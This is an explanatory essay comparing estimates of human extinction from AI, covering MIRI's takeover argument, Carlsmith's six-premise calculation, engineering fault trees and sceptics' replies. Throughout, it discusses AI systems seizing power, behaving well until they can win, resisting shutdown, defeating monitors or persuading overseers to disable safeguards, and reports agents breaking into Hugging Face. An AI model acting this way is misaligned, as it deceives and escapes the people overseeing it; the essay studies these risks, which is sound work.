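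Some optimists think a victorious AI would keep people alive to trade with them, since even a partner who is worse at everything can be worth trading with. MIRI replies that this fails when one side gains more by taking over, and that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. Others hope the AI would care about humans at least slightly. The supplement *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers that few of the many ways to care slightly are good for us. For example, an AI might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

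### Whether humanity would lose

MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times as fast as people do. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking. MIRI expects such a nation to beat the rest of the world for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

MIRI admits that technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time, just as a car 100 times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. It expects a superintelligence to overcome this limit by planning each test as carefully as space probe designers do, and by working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments.

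This step requires more than an AI that is cleverer than any individual. No genius has ever been a match for the whole of humanity, and humanity would have armies, power stations and other AI systems on its side. The comparison with chess, which MIRI borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, leaves this out because chess players start with equal forces. Stockfish would lose to plenty of amateurs if it started with only a king and a few pawns. The outcome depends on how far ahead the AI is when a conflict starts, and that depends on how quickly it improves.

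The main objection from a commenter on *The Problem* was that a takeover would be about a third as likely if the world had about three years with AI systems near human level before any were obviously superintelligent. That would lower a 90% estimate to 30%. MIRI expects the human-level stage to be short, partly because AI systems will help to improve AI. It also cites the board game Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. But an AI system can't practise taking over the world the way a program practises Go, by playing millions of games against itself overnight.

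### Only one attempt

The book treats the fifth step as the fundamental difficulty. Its supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides history into the period before any AI could kill everyone and the period after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and first make him the pretend dictator of your town to see how he behaves. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army.

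Many engineering projects have to work the first time, and some do. The authors say that builders of space probes, for example, succeed because they have reliable theories, and that AI researchers lack such theories. So the difficulty of a first attempt doesn't establish this step by itself. The step also requires that tests on weaker systems be a poor guide to stronger ones, and that the first serious mistake be beyond repair. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book, compares the task to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency.

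Developers could try to fool a weaker AI into believing it had a chance to take over, then see what it did. The authors reply that an AI that falls for this differs from one that understands a real opportunity in detail. They respond similarly to the proposal that several superintelligences police one another, saying it might work, but its first real test would also come when everyone's life depended on it.

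The strongest disagreement is about how much conditions would differ before and after AI systems could confidently take over. In a comment exchange under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant describes another as giving less than a 50% chance that the change would be substantial. The first participant finds this baffling, because an AI would mostly have no reason to betray people until it could win, and then it would have one. Neither side offered much further argument, and the first participant attributed the disagreement to a brute difference in intuition.

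The supplement's example from physics could support either side. Newton's theory passed a huge number of tests, but it would give the wrong results for a cargo sent to the stars at close to the speed of light. Yet the same theory is accurate enough to get probes to Neptune. Which of these cases superintelligence resembles more depends on how much changes when an AI gains the power to win, and nobody has measured that.

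### Why they treat extinction as the default

Being almost certain of the conclusion requires high confidence in every step, because the probabilities multiply. Few people dispute the first step. If each of the other four has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For that chance to reach 90%, each of the four would need a probability of about 97%.

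MIRI would probably object that this makes the case look more fragile than it is, because it expects many different paths to lead to the same outcome. Some of the steps can indeed be met in more than one way. Any one of the three reasons for killing people would be enough, and an AI that tried ten ways of seizing power would need only one to work. But the conclusion still depends on all the steps being true.

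MIRI also argues that not knowing what a superintelligence would do doesn't make good outcomes as likely as bad ones. A lottery player doesn't know which numbers will come up, but shouldn't conclude that the odds of winning are 50%. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and a steady supply of food, and most ways a powerful system could rearrange the planet would remove at least one of these. On this view, extinction can be predicted without knowing the details of what the system would do, but anyone who predicts survival has to explain what would preserve those conditions.

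The lottery comparison assumes that training picks goals more or less at random. Developers start from human writing and select for behaviour they like, so they are not drawing from all possible goals, and the number of deadly goals doesn't show how often training would produce one. The claim about defaults already relies on the second step, so it can't do much to support that step.

### Why Yudkowsky avoids percentages

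MIRI's leaders give a number for the probability of extinction, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has gone as high as 99.99%, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Yudkowsky prefers not to give one. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that most people have no training in putting numbers on their beliefs and that p(doom) has become a kind of astrological sign.

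He also says that his intuitions come as rough log-odds, and that forcing them into figures might damage his thinking. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and log-odds are the logarithm of that. Moving from 50% to 90% raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 9. Moving from 90% to 99% raises them to 99 to 1, a factor of 11, so the second move is slightly larger in log-odds. Someone who is sure only that the odds are very bad may have no good way to choose between 90% and 99%.

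One commenter in an online thread thought it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving an overall probability, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's. That seems fair, because "everyone dies" already implies a very high probability, and leaving out the number only makes the claim harder to check against the person's other beliefs.

### What the view predicts before the end

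Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would kill people, but their argument implies that, in the years before, AI systems should pursue goals more stubbornly and resist being changed or shut down as they get better at long tasks. The systems' first attempts at deception should be clumsy. MIRI thinks this stage misleads observers, who see how badly the systems scheme and conclude that scheming is nothing to worry about. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such behaviour can seem "kind of cute" for now. Later the warning signs might disappear, since a system able to defeat humanity would have good reason to behave well until it was ready to act.

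The evidence of 2025 and 2026 fits the early part of this story. Scribner notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Someone who accepts the five steps would take the incidents as evidence that training gives AI systems goals nobody asked for, and the report's finding as evidence that the systems are still too weak to get away with pursuing them.

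However, such incidents are only weak evidence for this view over milder ones. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a 95% chance of happening by now if extinction is nearly certain, and an 80% chance if the danger is real but moderate. Someone who began with the two views at even odds should now raise the probability of near-certain extinction from 50% to only 54%.

The last part of the prediction is more of a problem, because if bad behaviour supports the view and good behaviour only means that the AI is biding its time, it is hard to see what could count against the view. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. By the rules of probability, if the incidents of 2026 made the view more likely, several years of increasingly capable agents without such incidents would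 have had to make it at least a little less likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that and still say that good behaviour is weak evidence, because all of it comes from the period when an AI can't win. They put more weight on understanding how AI minds work. If researchers had a theory of this as dependable as the one behind space probes, it might justify trusting a system that nobody could test in advance.

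## The view that the risk is substantial but far from certain

Many people who have studied the problem for years accept much of MIRI's argument but doubt that every step will hold. Their estimates mostly range from a few percent to about a third. Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) lists 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill, 10–20% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and about 33% for Alexander himself.

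Alexander expects several generations of AI to come between today's systems and one that could kill everyone. He expects some of these to be as clever as the greatest human scientists and still cooperative enough to do useful work. Millions of copies might then solve the alignment problem (how to give AI the goals its makers intend) before anyone builds a system that dangerous.

### What the best-known figures refer to

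In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years, one of the earliest well-known estimates. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", so his estimate includes futures in which billions of people survive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) adopts the same definition.

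In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, publicly backed his former colleague Jacob Coxon in a post that the economist Tim Harford quotes: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of this narrower event at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

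Ord and Hubinger both put the risk at roughly 10%, but over different periods. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Ord's estimate comes to about 0.1% a year and Hubinger's to at least 1%, or about ten times as much. Hubinger's estimate is also for a worse outcome.

Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Scribner lists the same range as his p(doom), a vaguer term. Hinton puts little weight on the number, so the difference between 10% and 20% probably means very little. In August 2026 he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Harford cites a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

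Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios quotes him as writing only that "most people could die" in that case, so his probability of losing control is not an estimate of the probability that most people die.

### What Dario Amodei said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is often quoted as giving a 25% chance of doom. The figure comes from an interview on 17 September 2025, in which Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

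In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the reporter explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei doesn't mention extinction or deaths in the words Axios quotes.

Amodei's two percentages add up to 100. If the 25% referred only to extinction, every future in which people survive would have to count as going really, really well, including one in which a dictator uses AI to rule the world. He more likely meant to divide possible futures into good and bad ones. On that reading, his probability of extinction is at most 25% and could be much lower.

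Later accounts differ about what he meant. Windows Central described a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all", whereas TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* included threats to societal systems and badly misused AI. The broader reading fits his other warnings better. Four months later he wrote an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning of "civilization-level damage", which could happen without killing everyone.

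### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of these people have published a number without a calculation, but Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy (a large funder of research on AI risk), published both. He broke the danger into six premises about the world before 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

The premises concern what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. It also understands reasonably well what it would gain from having power over people.

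| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far | Share of all futures in which the chain stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
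| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith bases his 65% estimate for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress. He does not defend that forecast in the report and invites readers to substitute their own.

He gives an 80% probability that there will be incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities should help with many jobs that people want done. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs will do those jobs just as well.

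Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise is lower than MIRI's case would suggest because the premise concerns only the situations a system would actually meet. He agrees that it would be very difficult to build a system that would avoid seeking power in every possible situation. But developers can influence which situations a system meets, and they can also limit what it is able to do, monitor it, and penalise power-seeking during training. An unsafe system also has to look good enough for someone to use it, and Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceives its testers.

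If unsafe systems look attractive, he expects the least responsible companies or governments to use them and put pressure on the others to follow, so he puts the probability of serious damage at 65%. He doesn't go higher because he expects smaller accidents first, which should make people more careful, and because nobody wants to be responsible for a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

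A trillion dollars of damage is still far short of the end of human power. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance of going from one to the other, since the world might finally act after that much damage but might not. He gives the last premise 95%, though he says he has not thought about it much. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a future chosen by AI would turn out well.

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the report's six premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gives a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys "the entire future of the human species". There he describes the best available plan as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and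 says that working it out in detail made him more pessimistic.

Carlsmith's original estimate left a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. About half of that comes from futures in which APS systems are not feasible by 2070 or nobody has much reason to build them, which together have a 48% probability and don't depend on safety. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by then and that people will have strong reasons to build them, but who agrees with all his other numbers, should put the risk at 9.9%, close to his revised estimate. Fast progress in AI can therefore double a person's estimate without making them more pessimistic about alignment.

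None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions deaths. The outcome he describes is disempowerment, and he writes that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing goods and services that people want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his argument, likewise treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. To estimate the probability of an extinction-level event from his figures, one has to multiply the 5.4% for the first five premises by the chance that disempowerment would lead to such an event. A 10% chance gives 0.5%, and a 50% chance gives 2.7%.

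### How much the answer moves

Changing one factor in a product changes the whole product in the same proportion. Ten points are a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%, so a change of a given number of points has the most effect on the result when it is made to the premises with the lowest probabilities. The table shows how Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate changes when the premises are changed by ten points, one at a time. The last premise can rise only five points, to 100%.

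| Premise changed | Result if lower | Result if higher |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Incentives (80%) | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Difficulty of alignment (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Serious damage (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Existential catastrophe (95%) | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| All six together | 1.6% | 12.7% |

No single change affects the answer much, but raising all six probabilities multiplies it by about two and a half, and lowering all six cuts it to less than a third. The answer moves this much even though hardly anyone could defend choosing 75% over 65% on a question like this. Someone generally a little more pessimistic than Carlsmith would raise all six.

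Carlsmith ran a similar test with the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Six equally probable premises would each need a probability of 86% to give 40%, and 61% to give his 5.1%.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Such a calculation can go wrong through what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. People are reluctant to say 97% or 99% about anything uncertain, so adding steps tends to lower the answer even if the event is no less likely. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twenty give 12%, even if all twenty steps are bound to happen.

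A related mistake is to treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds, and a disaster requires three steps. Each step has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true would give each step, considered alone, a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. It is higher because the first step happening is evidence that alignment is hard, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

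Carlsmith can multiply his probabilities whether or not the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But it is psychologically hard to estimate probabilities under those conditions. To estimate the probability of disempowerment properly, he had to imagine a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, after all the warnings and safety work that came first. It's easy to write "given the earlier premises" and still answer from the point of view of someone in 2021.

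Carlsmith discusses these biases. He repeated the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also reversed the questions, estimating at each step the chance that things go well. The results hardly changed, but he had tried to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps, so he doubts that the exercise did much to remove the bias. A better test would give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the six-premise one.

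His other reply is that an estimate with few steps can mislead too. Someone asked directly for the chance that AI takes over by 2070 can easily forget how many things have to happen first. Some events do require many conditions, and a low probability is then correct.

Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for disasters of this kind, since one could happen even if a premise were false. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if they had no strong incentive to. He allows only a percentage point or two for all such cases.

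### Whether the chain leaves out ways to be saved

Other critics think Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate is too high because its steps omit ways people might be saved. Governments could ban a type of system after the first serious accident, or obedient AI could help contain disobedient AI. If Carlsmith had overlooked five safeguards, and each would stop a fifth of the disasters that got past the others, his estimate would fall to 1.7%.

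A missing safeguard is another step in the chain, so these critics are asking for what Yudkowsky warns against. Whether they are right depends on whether Carlsmith has already counted the safeguard. He discusses product recalls, new laws, international agreements and large bans, and notes that people have restricted nuclear power and human cloning despite reasons to use them. These responses are part of why he gives a 35% chance that serious damage never happens and, if it does, a 60% chance that it stops short of disempowerment. Anyone who adds them as extra steps would first have to raise his other numbers to avoid counting them twice.

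The steps can also depend on each other in a way that lowers the risk. A trillion dollars of damage would show that alignment had failed, which makes disempowerment more likely, but it would also alarm governments and could push them to intervene. Carlsmith's 40% is his guess at how these two effects balance, and there has been no comparable disaster to check it against.

He has two broader doubts that probably lower his estimate. The scenario seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, and he thinks this distorts his judgement in ways that are hard to correct. He says he has tried to allow roughly for both doubts in his numbers.

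### How engineers calculate the risk of disaster

Engineers also multiply probabilities along chains of failures, and regulators rely on the results. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method gained prominence during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries later adopted it. For a nuclear plant, analysts identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each.

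Risk analysts can use a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to its possible causes. If several things must go wrong together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each does not happen and subtracts the result from one.

Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both its pumps fail or the power goes out. In a given year, each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going out. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail with probability 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is about 1.1 in 1,000. Now suppose a flood with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring each year would disable both pumps. The total rises to about 6 in 1,000. An analyst who treated the pumps as independent would miss most of the risk, and the forecaster who treated the steps to an AI disaster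 as independent made the same mistake.

Carlsmith's argument follows only one path through such a tree. A full tree would also have branches for misuse of AI and for disasters caused by systems that aren't APS systems. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, took that broader approach. It estimated that if AGI is developed by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe is 6% from loss of control and 12% from all causes related to AGI. Carlsmith's figure, given that APS systems are feasible, is 5.1% divided by 65%, or about 8%. Its closeness to the 6% estimate is weak support for either, because people entering a contest run by Carlsmith's employer had probably read his report.

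A bigger difference is that in engineering, manufacturers can measure how often pumps and transformers fail, and an analyst can combine those rates according to how the parts connect. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI can also develop ways to fail that aren't on the analyst's diagram. The researchers compare modelling an AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

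A power-seeking AI might look for another way to reach its goal when a safeguard stops it, unlike a pump that has been stopped by a valve. The chance that one safeguard fails could then depend on what the AI has learned about the others, even if engineers designed each one separately. The flood in the earlier example causes the same sort of problem, but an AI, unlike a flood, could choose when to act.

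Wisakanto and colleagues propose a systematic assessment like the ones engineers use, but with less precise estimates. Assessors would examine an AI system's abilities and how each could lead to harm, record their evidence and assumptions, and place each risk in a broad band, which might cover a factor of ten. Carlsmith's best guesses, which range from 1% to 10%, would just fill one band of that width, while his full range of 1% to 40% would extend into the next. Recording assumptions would make it easier to see why two assessors disagree, but it would not supply the missing failure rates. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that none of these estimates comes from a validated method.

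### A mathematician examines the argument

In October 2026, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers published *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), his attempt to think the question through. He explains that he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Until recently, climate change had worried him more.

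Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of first, the next contains the standard replies, and the third contains the answers to those replies. He says his own objections, including those he made in a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, had mostly come from the bottom layer.

His main objection then was to a very early step in the argument. An AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he wasn't sure it would have any. Carlsmith's premises require an AI to plan towards a goal, as the chess program Stockfish already does, but not to have wants in the sense of feelings.

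A stronger objection is that people may not need such planners, because narrower programs could do the work. Carlsmith already allows for this by giving a 20% chance that the incentives to build such planners won't be strong. Raising that chance to 50% would only lower his estimate of the risk from 5.1% to 3.2%, so this objection alone cannot make the risk negligible.

Gowers now takes the danger more seriously. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and thought it better than he had expected. He says he is still far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but his case for working on the problem doesn't depend on an exact probability. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the initial risk is 5% or 30%, though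 it leaves open whether mathematicians can lower the risk at all.

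## The view that extinction by AI this century is very unlikely

The low estimates differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median sceptic in the 2023 study put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a review of Carlsmith's report, put the chance of the catastrophe the report describes at 0.00002% by 2070, or one in five million.

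The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often counted among these sceptics. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a powerful tool, like electricity, that people can and should keep under control. They give no probability of extinction because they think nobody can estimate one, and they say they describe the median outcome. Someone could accept their whole account of the most likely future and still give a disastrous one a 10% chance.

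### Forecasters who expected slow progress

Each team in the tournament summarised its members' reasons, and Hadshar quotes the summaries at length. Many forecasters gave low probabilities partly because they doubted that anyone would build powerful enough AI in time. One team called current research "a dead end for AGI" and thought AGI would require something better than deep learning. Others pointed out that AI enthusiasts had a long record of predicting breakthroughs that never came. One team expected hostile states, protesters and criminals to attack AI systems so often that progress would slow or even reverse.

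Events since then count against most of these doubts. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably cost about $60 million, according to a commenter on Hadshar's post. In May 2026 an article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google for overselling a demonstration of its AI agents, but still reported "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Anyone whose forecast was low mainly because AI seemed to be stuck should now raise it, although deep learning may still fail to produce AGI.

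Two other reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, put the risk at 0.5% and 0.4%, partly because they gave only a 25% and a 30% chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by 2070. If they became certain of feasibility and changed nothing else, their estimates would rise to about 2% and 1.4%.

The effect is harder to measure for the superforecasters. Their median rose to 1% when the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070, but that question didn't name AI as the cause, and they had already given 1% for extinction from any cause. Some or all of the rise may therefore come from the change of question. With the same assumption but a later deadline of 2200, their median for extinction was 3%.

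Other sceptics never relied on slow progress, so they need another reason to think the risk is so low. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said that the sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, while the worried group gave 88%. If the sceptics became certain of it, their 0.12% risk estimate would rise only to about 0.13%. The Institute also went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most of them didn't want to change their forecasts.

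### Whether AI would want that much power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but denies that we can infer from this what the AI would do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people find world domination "rather unappealing". The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain aims so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

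Some researchers have tried to support such claims with mathematics. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts the ways an agent's values could be rearranged among the states it might end up in. In a simplified version, an AI can shut down, which leads to one state, or keep running and choose among three. It could rank the four states in 24 orders, and shutdown comes first in six of them. If all orders are equally likely, the AI has a 75% chance of preferring to keep running, and that chance rises as more states become available to a running AI.

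Thorstad points out that an AI that avoids shutdown has not thereby taken over the world. He also questions the argument from counting preference orders. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of 97 states that the AI can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. Dreamland then contains the AI's favourite of the 100 states in 97% of possible preference orders, so by the same reasoning most AIs would choose to enter it. If that conclusion is true, engineers have an easy fix, and if it seems absurd, the counting is also weak evidence about shutdown. Thorstad's deeper objection, which also applies to MIRI's lottery comparison, is that training doesn't assign values at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady at a street crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

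Thorstad also thinks the standard examples of training gone wrong come from very simple systems. In one, an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

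People who are more worried about extinction reply that a system can know the approved answer without caring about it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something harmful on their own, which is a reason not to rely much on what a chatbot says it would do. But breaking into a company is a long way from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad never claimed that AI would be perfectly behaved.

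A bigger limitation is that Thorstad aims to show only that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Even if he is right, the claim could still be true. A reader who had been convinced by those arguments should return to whatever probability seemed reasonable without them, and people disagree about that probability.

### Slow adoption

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and institutions to use them. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. According to the British magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology,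 yet it employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. If institutions hand over responsibility to AI this slowly, they have time to find a system's faults before much depends on it.

Rapid progress in AI doesn't refute this argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Evidence that organisations were handing important decisions to untested systems would weaken the argument far more.

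However, an attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point themselves in a May 2026 essay on government intervention. They base their argument about jobs on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. A misaligned AI seems not to have to wait either, since it could do damage from inside the company that built it before any hospital or bank had bought it. So although slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that people will soon hand control to AI, it is a poor argument against an AI being able to take control itself.

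oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the two authors are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that this is the wrong question. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although it's one area where a mistake could kill a great many people.

### Many systems and many safeguards

Several teams in the tournament expected people to keep AI within limits. One wrote that "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI." Another expected AI systems to have narrow functions and built-in fail-safes, or to be checked by other AGIs. Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident in having a human approve every decision, since the human may approve everything without looking. They prefer methods engineers already use, such as circuit breakers, constant monitoring, and giving each program access only to what its task requires. Simpler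 and more reliable AI systems could also oversee more capable ones. They think such measures can control an AI even if its goals are wrong, and that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system from the inside.

Such safeguards could justify a very low estimate if they failed independently. But a single flaw could defeat several at once, as the flood disabled the reactor's pumps, perhaps because the monitoring AI systems are copies of the one they monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about shared flaws, so they want many different models in use. They compare reliance on a single AI model to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which let computer worms spread widely. Forecasters on the worried side answered that more developers also means more chances for a mistake, since "all it takes is one careless actor", as one team put it.

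Most of these safeguards also fail if an AI can persuade the people in charge to switch them off. The essay predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments in which people agree to give small sums to charity can't settle this, because people often give such sums anyway.

### Warnings before a disaster

Many sceptics expect smaller disasters to come first and frighten people into acting. The optimists on one tournament team thought regulation would develop if AI became a risk. Another team argued that an AI trying to seize mines and chip factories would have to deal with the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites steamboats, meatpacking and aviation among the industries in which governments intervened after companies neglected safety.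 Regulators introduced curbs on trading after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

These are good reasons to lower an estimate, but lowering it very far takes a lot of confidence. Suppose the risk would be 10% without any warning. If there is an 80% chance of a serious but survivable accident first, and a 50% chance that the response to it would prevent extinction, the risk falls by 40%, to 6%. To lower the risk to 0.1%, the product of the two probabilities would have to be 99%, so both the warning and an adequate response would have to be almost certain.

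Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected in his review of Carlsmith's report that the world could fail to get a suitable warning in many ways. Soares, in another review, argued that only a narrow range of abilities would let an AI do enormous damage and still leave people able to correct the problem. He didn't expect governments to respond well even if warned. The historical examples don't rebut his argument, because a steamboat that explodes can't hide its faults from inspectors or try to stop them from fixing the next one.

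The evidence so far is mixed. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning that people survived and noticed, as the sceptics would expect, but the response is less encouraging. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor sound more worried in the May 2026 essay. They complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience (society's ability to limit harm and recover from it), and partly blame sclerosis in the US federal government.

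### Several unlikely things at once

Sceptics also argue that extinction would require many conditions, any of which might not be met. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tests three of them against the record of 2023 to 2025: that AI rapidly improves itself, that this leads to superintelligence, and that the result is misaligned and deadly. Many tournament forecasters added that the AI would also have to kill people in the remotest places on Earth.

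Thorstad's review put a number on each of Carlsmith's six premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% |
| Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 0.1% |
| Serious damage | 65% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

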